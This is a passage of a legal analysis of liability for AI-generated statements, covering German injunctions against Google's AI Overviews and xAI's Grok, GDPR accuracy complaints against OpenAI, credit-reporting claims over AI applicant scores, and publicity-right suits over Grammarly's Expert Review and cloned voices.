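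Google argued that it had only displayed what third parties had published. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine need not check the pages it lists and has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The judges reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines and that a search company usually has no contact with the websites' authors.

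Neither reason applied to the overviews, in the Munich court's view. People can find what they need from the list of links, so the overviews are useful but not essential. Google can also check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it relies on. The court had three main grounds for treating the text as Google's own:

- The overviews answered the question in their own words and under their own headings, including a section of advice that no linked page set out in that way.
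- They contained claims that none of the linked pages made, such as the connection with the other companies.
- Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

The court also considered a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, which held Google responsible for suggested search terms, though generally only once it knew of a possible violation. Autocomplete proposes a question to the user, whereas the overview went well beyond that by giving an answer.

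LG München I thought it might be right to require a complaint before Google had to check an overview, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. The court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. That limit would have left the publishers without a remedy for an inaccurate overview that was not obviously unlawful, because they could not sue the linked websites, which had never accused them of anything. The United States would have the same gap if Section 230 protected Google in Keene's case.

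Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that a speaker is normally responsible for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German law already applies this rule to front-page headlines, because many people read nothing else. The judges added that the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if readers had to check every link.

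The court also found that the overviews gave no indication that they might be unreliable, so it did not rule on a prominent warning inside the text, such as the one Google says it displayed in Keene's case. The court's point about headlines would still count against Google, but the facts would be different if a clear warning appeared next to the accusation.

### Google's statement, but hardly its opinion

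The Munich judges classified the phrase "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because its judgement outweighed its factual core. They still banned it because it rested on an untrue connection with other companies. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight against the publishers' reputation because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction, and because offering AI search was mainly a commercial activity.

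The overview was therefore Google's statement for liability purposes, but it counted only weakly as Google's speech. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a machine's output without sharing the views it appears to express. Together, they give an AI company less protection than a journalist would have for writing the same sentence.

Google won on two of the publishers' demands. The court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm. Because this claim does not harm a company's reputation, the publishers had to prove it false, and they had not. The court also refused to ban a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found that neither overview contained it. That is puzzling, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme that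 does exactly this. The judges may have thought that the warning described the scheme rather than the publishers, but few readers would notice the difference.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google publicly opposed the ruling, and Xpert.Digital quotes a statement that Google planned to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have been reported since. An appeal would not bring a ruling from Germany's highest civil court, because interim cases end at the regional appeal level.

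### Grok and the Hamburg order

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result eight months earlier. On August 6, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, replied publicly to a user with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. It listed Campact, a campaigning association, as getting a high share of its income from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

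LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI was responsible for what the Grok account posted and had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. The court also rejected the idea that users discount a post because an AI wrote it, reasoning that Grok described its answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. This was an interim order, issued on September 23 without a hearing. xAI had been given a chance to respond and had offered no evidence that Grok's claim was true.

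Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the court took the case because the post was in German, was addressed to German users and concerned a German association, not merely because people in Germany can use X.

The Hamburg order is weaker authority than the Munich judgment, since xAI submitted no evidence and the reasoning on AI takes up three short paragraphs. It also concerned a public post on an account xAI ran, so it gives less guidance about private conversations with a chatbot. But the Hamburg court went further than the Munich court on one point, finding a company responsible for an AI statement without discussing any earlier complaint.

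### An order that needs no fault

Both German courts granted injunctions, which are orders to stop, under a rule that originally protected property owners from interference and that judges have extended to reputation. The claimant must show an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again, but not that anyone was careless. German law does require fault for damages, and neither court awarded any.

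In the United States, libel plaintiffs usually sue for money, and those suing over AI statements have had trouble proving fault. American judges are also reluctant to forbid speech, though some will ban repetition of a statement after a final ruling that it is false. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor, would not have needed an expert on careful AI design to get a German injunction, but the injunction would not have compensated it for its cancelled contracts.

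Campact got its order seven weeks after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs about four months after the first search. Keene's case moved much more slowly. He first complained in May 2025, and his case had only just got past Google's motion to dismiss in late 2026.

For AI text, the risk of repetition is particularly easy to establish. German courts presume that an unlawful statement will recur unless the defendant signs an undertaking to pay a penalty if it does. Google had not signed one. It argued that the overviews had changed and now included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company, but by its own account it could not rule out the old claims returning. An AI company that defends itself by stressing how unpredictable its system is would therefore help the claimant show a risk of repetition.

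Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the court refused to confine the ban to Germany. The same fine could apply to xAI. Fault matters again here, because German courts punish a breach only if the defendant was to blame for it. They also extend such bans to statements that are the same in substance, so a new paraphrase may count as a breach. If an overview repeats the accusation against the publishers, Google will have to show what it did to prevent this. American courts ask a similar question in negligence cases, but in the German case Google would already be under an order about a particular accusation.

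### A Canadian case that ended early

A Canadian lawsuit could have provided a third answer, but the plaintiff withdrew it. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports his claim that an AI Overview contained false statements that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry.

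Canadian defamation law favours plaintiffs more than American law does. As in England, the plaintiff does not have to prove fault, and the defendant has to prove that the words were true or establish another defence. Canada also has no general equivalent of Section 230. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), its Supreme Court held that linking to a defamatory page does not in itself publish what the page contains, but that a person who presents the material in a way that repeats the accusation does publish it. On that reasoning, Google would not normally publish an accusation by linking to it in ordinary search results, but it would if an AI overview stated the accusation in full.

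No judge will apply that reasoning to MacIsaac's claim for now, because on July 29, 2026, he filed a notice ending the suit. A plaintiff who discontinues a case in Ontario can ordinarily sue again, unless he has agreed not to or the deadline for suing has passed.

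## Accuracy and correction under data-protection and credit-reporting law

The people and companies who sued for defamation all complained of a false statement that could damage a reputation. But under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, people can object to a company's information about them because it is wrong, even if the mistake flatters them. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also imposes a duty of accuracy, but only for reports that help somebody decide about matters such as a job, a loan or a tenancy.

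Under the GDPR, a person can claim compensation even if nobody else has read the information. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal company had used statistics to infer that a man had a strong affinity with a particular political party. It had not shared this with anyone, but he was offended when he found out. The EU's Court of Justice held that he had to prove the breach had caused him some damage, but that even minor distress could be enough.

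The GDPR protects only living people, however, so neither Wolf River Electric nor the Munich publishers could have relied on it.

### From a false answer to a complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb (2025), the Vienna privacy organisation that represents him, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder a third. It said the bodies were in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim and that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and their real age gap is close to the one in the story.

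As far as the complaint shows, Holmen was the only person who read this answer. An American court would probably dismiss a libel suit for lack of publication, and an English one would doubt that his reputation had suffered serious harm. Neither problem defeats a GDPR complaint, and noyb filed one with Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, on March 20, 2025.

Such a complaint must concern *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true, private or stored in a file under the person's name. An answer that gives Holmen's full name and says he committed crimes that ChatGPT invented is still about him.

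The complaint must also identify the *data controller*, the body that decides why and how to process the data. noyb named OpenAI OpCo, the American company that it says runs ChatGPT. A business that builds the model into its own product, such as a recruitment tool, will usually also be a controller for what the product does with applicants' data. A company cannot easily avoid this role by arguing that somebody else wrote the content. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian classified-ads site was a controller of the personal data in an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The operator could not rely on the EU's liability exemption for companies that host other people's content.

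Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate, given the purpose for which it uses the data. OpenAI's terms state that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". This warning shows only that errors happen, which is possible even after a company has taken every reasonable step, so noyb goes too far in treating it as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply. noyb has a better argument about what was reasonable. A system with almost no data about a private man could reply that it has no information about him, and OpenAI would need to explain why it could not have trained ChatGPT to do that.

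The GDPR also gives Holmen the right to ask the company directly for a copy of his data, any available information about its source, correction of inaccurate data and, in some circumstances, erasure. The company normally has a month to respond. Holmen received what noyb calls a "template-answer".

If the response is inadequate, the person can complain to a regulator for free. The regulator can order a correction, restrict or ban the processing, and fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model (train it further) to describe Holmen accurately. noyb also suggested a fine.

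Under the GDPR, the controller must be able to show that it complied. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but under the GDPR OpenAI must be able to explain what it did and why that was enough.

### Two complaints and no decision

noyb had filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, with the Austrian regulator. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the figure was him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way of doing so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block everything else about him as well. It also did not disclose what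 data it held on him or where the data came from.

A wrong birth date is a useful test case because it harms almost nobody and anyone with the relevant document can check it. If the right to correction does not work for a birth date, it is unlikely to work for anything more complicated.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border complaints. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, so its cases go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). noyb tried to avoid this in both cases. It argued in Holmen's complaint that the Dublin office mostly sold the service, had only 22 employees visible on LinkedIn and had no real power over the model.

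The argument failed. The Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birth-date case alone, and the DPC passed the case to a complaint-handling unit the following January. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025, with no later entry. By June 2025 the DPC had also taken over Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending on November 24, 2026, twenty months after filing it.

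An earlier complaint may indicate how these cases will end. In 2023 somebody in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI said it has no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but found no trace of the complainant's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant did not reply to the DPC's last message, so the DPC treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn, nineteen months after it began.

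The DPC closes most such cases by amicable settlement. In 2025 it concluded 208 cross-border complaints under the GDPR's cooperation procedure, 163 of them by settlement and only six by decision, according to a Mondaq summary of its annual report. Like private settlements in defamation cases, these settlements produce no ruling that other people can use.

Italy's regulator acted more forcefully, temporarily restricting ChatGPT in March 2023 and later fining OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the many provisions the regulator found OpenAI had breached. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

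The regulators have agreed collectively that warning users about unreliable output is not enough to meet the accuracy requirement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents all of them, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT and published its preliminary views in May 2024 as the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). According to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to supply accurate facts. But users may take invented statements as true, so the company must tell them how unreliable the output is. The report adds that such warnings are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This is almost the reverse of the reasoning in *Walters*,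 where the warnings helped to defeat the claim. The taskforce's view does not bind courts, and no regulator has yet enforced it in a decision that survived.

### Whether a filter corrects anything

If the DPC upholds either complaint, it will have to decide what counts as correcting a language model. OpenAI could delete the stored conversation, which is easy but does not change later answers. It could also filter ChatGPT's output, or change the model itself through more training or "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular information.

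noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that filtering only hides the false data, and that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares. Hamburg's data-protection regulator takes nearly the opposite view, in a discussion paper that *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a study of document processing, reproduces as sample text. It holds that language models do not store personal data at all, so people can demand correction of a system's input and output but not of the model. The EDPB was more cautious in December 2024. It advised that a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and that regulators must judge each one separately.

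Holmen's case shows a difficulty with noyb's position. If ChatGPT made up the murders by following the usual pattern of a crime report, the model never contained a false record about him that OpenAI could find and delete. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues more generally that the right to correction presumes somebody can trace the error, which is rarely possible with generated text. It also criticises regulators for treating good training data as a guarantee of good output.

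That criticism applies to part of the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft the board released for consultation in July. The draft recommends collecting data from reliable sources, recording its date and checking random samples. None of these steps would have prevented a story that appeared in no source. But the draft also provides that output should be accurate when developers expect a model to produce personal data. Testing the output is the sensible way to check compliance, because a regulator can ask the model about Holmen several hundred times, in different words, before and after a fix.

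Even on that approach, a filter that blocks a name looks more like erasure than correction. Holmen would probably be happy with silence. But Schrems is a public figure, and if ChatGPT refused to discuss him, he and anyone who wanted to read about him would lose accurate information about his work along with the wrong birthday. According to William Fry, the taskforce noticed that OpenAI was encouraging people to ask for erasure instead of correction because correction was technically difficult. Name filters have become a feature of chatbots, but the GDPR treats correction and erasure as separate rights, and a company that can only ever provide one has not fully complied.

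The EDPB's draft leaves open whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy principle. Its most relevant passage concerns sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. If a system reveals such data, the draft says, the controller should stop the disclosure immediately, for example with a stronger filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. This suggests that a filter is acceptable as an emergency measure but not always as the final one. The passage doesn't cover birth dates or invented murders, though, and the draft acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

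OpenAI now has another method for handling correction requests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains that the model searches the web for current public information about a person and uses it in the answer. The method came to light in Canada, where four privacy regulators published the Office's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) in May. They examined the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe* reports that they found ChatGPT had not complied with privacy law. OpenAI also promised to explain better, within six months, how users can challenge ChatGPT's accuracy, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

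Adding web search to ChatGPT has apparently fixed the error about Holmen. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that his complaint concerned a version without search, and noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer. But search can correct an error only if the right answer is on the web. Someone whose birth date appears nowhere online would have to publish it to get it corrected, which is a strange result for a privacy law. Search also introduces new errors, as James Keene found.

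### Correcting an opinion

The GDPR covers evaluative claims as well as factual ones. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script as personal data. The Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments about a person. A chatbot's claim that the imaginary surgeon Dr Marrable is careless, or its rating of her safety as 3 out of 10, is therefore also her personal data.

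It is less clear what she could have corrected. The court held that Nowak could not use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers, since the script accurately recorded what he had known at the time. It said there would be an inaccuracy if, for example, the examiners had attached another candidate's script to his name or lost some of his pages, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

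These examples fit AI errors well. Microsoft's Bing in effect attached another man's script to Jeffery Battle. A summary that relies on half of a source resembles an exam with missing pages. The example about the comments is harder to apply, because it involves an examiner with an opinion, and nobody at the company assessed Dr Marrable. A score of 3 is arguably always inaccurate, since it purports to record an assessment that never took place. A company would reply that a sentence generated on request does not record anything. English defamation law has the same difficulty in deciding who holds a chatbot's opinion.

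Dr Marrable can challenge the facts behind the opinion. If the chatbot calls her careless because of eleven lawsuits and there was only one, the number is inaccurate and the company has to deal with it. Article 16 also lets people add a statement to data that is misleadingly incomplete. For example, Dr Marrable could add that the patient dropped the case. This works for a file, where the statement can be stored with the opinion, but it is unclear how a company would attach it to every future answer.

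Dr Marrable may do better with the right to object under Article 21. People can object, for reasons relating to their own situation, when a company relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using their data, as AI developers usually do. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would have to justify judging Dr Marrable at all, and she would not need to prove that "careless" is false, which nobody can do. The company could, however, point to patients' interest in learning about surgeons.

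### The exemption for journalism

A right to correct opinions could easily be used to suppress criticism. Article 85 of the GDPR therefore requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to exempt journalism, academic work, art and literature where necessary. The exemptions vary by country. Since *Satamedia* (2008), the Court of Justice has interpreted journalism broadly, to include disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, even for profit.

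An AI company may not qualify for the journalism exemption. In *Google Spain* (2014), the court thought that a search engine, unlike the publishers of the pages it lists, did not appear to process data for journalism. A chatbot is arguably even further from journalism, because it typically answers one user in private and no editor has decided that the public should know. A newspaper that used a chatbot to help write a profile of Dr Marrable would have a much better claim to the exemption.

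Freedom of expression also limits erasure directly. Under Article 17, a person cannot insist on erasure where the data is necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information, including that of readers. This exception protects accurate criticism better than invented claims. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people wanted Google to remove links to articles that they said contained false claims. The court held that a search engine must remove a link if the person provides evidence that a significant part of the content is manifestly inaccurate, though the company does not have to investigate for itself. It reasoned that the right to inform the public does not include spreading information that is inaccurate in this way. A certificate showing no convictions would settle Holmen's case on this test, but no document could show that Dr Marrable is careful.

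### Scores in the European Union

American defamation law often protects a rating as opinion, but European law regulates scores because of how people use them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

The Court of Justice applied this to scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had given a lender a score predicting whether a woman would repay, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, perform or end a contract.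 Otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This reasoning applies well to recruitment software that rates job applicants and hides those below a threshold, but less well to a general chatbot. A patient who reads a chatbot's rating of "3 out of 10" for a surgeon and chooses another has arguably drawn strongly on a score, but losing one patient rarely has a significant effect on a surgeon. The effect might be significant if most of her patients came to rely on the same chatbot.

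The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some scores. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that evaluate people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers private companies as well as governments, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

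The Act's prohibition, often called a ban on social scoring, does not cover most ratings. A hospital could use a rating of Dr Marrable's surgical results to decide whether she should operate, but a bank that used it to refuse her a mortgage would be much closer to what the Act prohibits. A chatbot that gives one user a single rating of someone has probably not evaluated that person over time, and the rating may have no consequences.

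### Credit reports and job applicants in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to correct personal data, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people strong rights over *consumer reports*. These are reports from an agency that gathers or evaluates information about people, which somebody uses or expects to use to decide on credit, insurance, employment or similar matters. The definition extends beyond finances to a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", so it plainly includes evaluative claims.

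Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If somebody disputes an entry, the agency must reinvestigate for free, usually within 30 days, and remove or change anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. People can recover $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations without proving a financial loss. In return, the Act bars many defamation claims against agencies over the contents of these reports unless the agency acted with malice.

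Thomas Robins's case against Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people, shows how the Fair Credit Reporting Act differs from defamation law. His profile described him as a married, fairly affluent man in his fifties with a job and a graduate degree. Robins said all of this was wrong, and argued that the profile made him look overqualified while he was out of work. Such flattering errors would not support a libel claim, but in 2017 a federal appeals court let him sue under the Act. Federal courts still require a concrete injury, which the tenant in the RentGrow case could not show.

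An ordinary chatbot probably falls outside the Act, because its developer does not supply answers for use in hiring or lending, and may forbid such use in its terms. But the terms are not conclusive if the company markets its product for those purposes. Spokeo's site had a notice that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the Federal Trade Commission still pursued the company for marketing profiles to recruiters. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012.

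Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to apply the Act to AI ratings. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Eightfold's software helps large employers sort applicants. The lawsuit alleges that Eightfold gathers information about candidates from outside their applications, scores each from 0 to 5 on how well they match the job, and removes low scorers before a human sees them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates choose to share or its customers provide.

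The applicants complain that they never received the notice, the copy of the report and the chance to dispute it that the Act requires. They do not have to prove that any score was wrong, which would be almost impossible. If they win, applicants could check the facts behind their scores, and a mistake such as a missing degree would be easy to correct, even though the score itself is a judgement.

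The central dispute is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency or a supplier of software. *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019) concerned a program that mortgage lenders used to assess borrowers, which had wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale of a house as a foreclosure. A federal appeals court ruled that Fannie Mae, which licensed the program, was not an agency, because it was the lenders who used it to evaluate people. Eightfold can make the same argument about employers. The applicants' best reply is that Eightfold allegedly adds information of its own, which Fannie Mae did not do. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in October 2024 that algorithmic scores of workers can be consumer reports, but withdrew it seven months later.

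## Using a real person's name or voice to deliver opinions

Courts have trouble identifying who, if anyone, holds an opinion that a chatbot generates. Some AI products attribute such opinions to real people by name, whether or not those people agree with them or know about them.

Suppose a student asks an AI system about Ruth Oddie, a living novelist, and reads that "Ruth Oddie writes badly." Another student uploads an essay and receives "Ruth Oddie's review of your essay", which calls the opening weak. The first answer is a judgement about Oddie, so she would look to defamation and data-protection law, but the sentence is probably protected opinion. The second answer contains no criticism of her and may even match the advice she would have given. She would object that a company used her name to sell advice she never gave, which is a matter for the right of publicity.

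### What the right of publicity covers

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 posters without asking her. The legislature responded the next year by passing what is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. The statute forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. California's statute, which dates from 1971, covers knowing use of a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products as well as in advertising. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, the lawyer Schneider (2026) counts more than 30 states with such statutes, though other counts are lower.

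The use must be commercial, but it doesn't have to be false or insulting, and the person doesn't have to be famous. Charging money for a publication doesn't automatically make every mention of a person in it a commercial use. Schneider notes that New York's statute generally doesn't cover references to real people in news, commentary, satire and creative works.

New York courts apply these exceptions generously. In *Finger v. Omni Publications* (1990), a magazine illustrated an article about caffeine and the speed of sperm with a photograph of a couple and their six children, who had no connection with the research. The family lost because the court saw a real relationship between a large family and an article about fertility. "Ruth Oddie writes badly" is much more closely connected to Oddie, who is its subject, and it makes no difference that the student pays for the chatbot.

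The review is about the student's essay, not Oddie. If the student could get identical comments from an unnamed writing assistant, Oddie's name adds only her reputation, which the company is charging for. The review may therefore fall within the right. It would probably fall outside if it appeared on a comedy site that published obviously absurd reviews under famous novelists' names.

California courts also ask whether the defendant added significant creative elements or mainly sold the person's identity. In 2001 the state's supreme court ruled against an artist who had sold T-shirts bearing realistic drawings of the Three Stooges. An AI company could argue that its software wrote every word of the review. But the student chose it for the name, so a judge might well decide that the company was mainly selling the person's fame. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes a similar dispute,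 in which a reality-television contestant sued the maker of Reface, an app that swaps people's faces into pictures. In 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his claim.

### False endorsement

Oddie might also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Section 43(a) prohibits using a name commercially in a way that is likely to mislead people about whether somebody is connected with a product or has approved it. She would need to show that students were likely to think she had written the reviews or agreed to the use of her name.

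The singer Tom Waits refused to make advertisements, so the snack company Frito-Lay hired an impersonator to sing in his style in a radio commercial for Doritos. Waits sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld $2.375 million in damages because the imitation violated his right to his voice. It agreed that the commercial was also a false endorsement, but cancelled a separate $100,000 award for that because it compensated him for the same harm.

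A prominent notice that Oddie had nothing to do with the reviews would weaken a claim of false endorsement, since fewer students would be misled. But it would do much less to defeat a claim under New York's statute, which depends on whether she consented.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly, which by its own account has 40 million daily users, gave customers paying $12 a month a tool called Expert Review. The journalist Julia Angwin, who founded the news organisations The Markup and Proof News, later sued Grammarly's owner, which had renamed itself Superhuman in 2025, over the tool. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, by her lawyers Romer-Friedman and Berman (2026), reproduces what customers saw. The software displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments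 such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside passages of the customer's text. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert and a button that inserted sample wording.

Other experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Angwin alleges that the company asked none of them. She found out from *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had learned from The Verge that he was on the list. When Newton tested the tool on a colleague's article, it used the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, to recommend opening with sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers. A statement that the experts had no affiliation with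 Grammarly appeared a few hundred words down a support page.

Some of the advice was worse than bland. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes a suggestion that appeared under her name for a news article about hospital websites sending patients' information to Facebook. It proposed replacing the first sentence with a story about a patient called Laura, whom the software had made up. A reporter who followed that advice could lose her job, and a colleague who saw it might think Angwin approves of inventing people.

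Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out by email. This was a poor substitute for consent, because there was no public list of the experts and many of them could not have known they were included. New York's statute also requires consent before the use. On March 11, 2026, two days after Newton's article, Angwin sued in federal court in New York, and the company disabled the tool the same day. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised on LinkedIn and acknowledged that the company had fallen short, according to The Verge Today's *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026). He also said the legal claims were without merit.

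Angwin makes four claims: under New York's statute, under California's statute, under California's judge-made right of publicity, and for unjust enrichment, which would make the company give up money it should not have earned. She did not plead defamation or false endorsement, which makes sense for a class action because either claim would raise separate questions about each writer, such as what the software had written under that name, how many customers recognised the name and what they believed. On the publicity claims, she can argue that Superhuman treated hundreds of people the same way by selling a product that used their names without asking.

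Mehrotra's main defence is that the tool gave credit. Futurism's *Called Out* quotes him as saying "to attribute you, you have to use your name", and he distinguished this from impersonation. The argument has some merit. A paid writing guide may explain how Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* sets a scene and suggest that readers try it, and Grammarly's longer explanations did refer to that book. But giving credit means telling readers what somebody wrote, and Carreyrou did not write the advice about glass towers. Angwin says the comments looked just like those in a Word or Google document, where the name beside a comment is that of the person who typed it.

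The choice of state law could also limit what Angwin wins. She lives in New York but wants California law to cover the whole country because Superhuman built the tool in San Francisco. Schneider says that most courts apply the law of the state where the person lives. If the court does that here, she keeps her New York claim, but writers elsewhere would depend on their own states' laws, and a single national class would be harder to justify.

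The other problem is the suit's claim that more than $5 million is at stake. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750 a person, or $375,000 for 500 writers. Most of the difference would have to come from the value of the names or Superhuman's profits from the tool, and Mehrotra says few people used it.

Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John Koeltl. There appears to be no ruling yet, so nobody knows whether an American court will accept Angwin's theory.

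Newton points out that anyone can paste a draft into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to edit "the way Casey Newton would", and that the chatbot's developer won't ask his permission or pay him either. He still thinks Grammarly behaved worse because it chose the names and sold the result as a feature, though the difference is smaller than he would like. The law will probably make a similar distinction. When the user supplies the name, the company has a better argument that it sold a general tool and did not trade on Newton's reputation. That argument weakens if the company advertises the ability or offers a ready-made "Casey Newton" character, so two products could carry quite different legal risks even if they generate the same text.

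### Cloned voices and the new laws

A court has already ruled in a voice-cloning case. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively, after the buyers assured them that the recordings were for internal use only. The buyers turned out to work for the AI company Lovo, which used the recordings to make voice clones and sold them under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast. One of Lovo's founders had said that customers could "make that voice say anything that you want", so a subscriber could use Lehrman's cloned voice to endorse a politician he opposes.

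In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025), a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the trademark and copyright claims but let the actors continue under sections 50 and 51. Copyright protects a particular recording, not a new one that merely imitates the voice, as Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains. False endorsement also fits these facts poorly, because a customer who chose "Kyle Snow" had no reason to think that Lehrman had approved anything. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the judge rejected Lovo's argument that New York's newer rules on digital replicas of dead people implied that the living had no such protection.

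Legislatures have responded to clones like these and to fake videos by creating rights over *digital replicas*, realistic computer-generated imitations of a person. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was the first state law aimed at AI voice clones. It protects both a person's real voice and simulations of it, and people can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation, as well as anyone who supplies tools made mainly for producing them. Tennessee also protects names, but under an older provision about advertising and selling. That protection would apply to a review of an essay under Oddie's name only if the review fell within the provision.

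The federal NO FAKES Act is still a bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. It would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones. The sponsors strengthened its free speech protections in May, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators still raised First Amendment concerns at the committee's meeting. The bill will lapse in January unless both chambers approve it before then.

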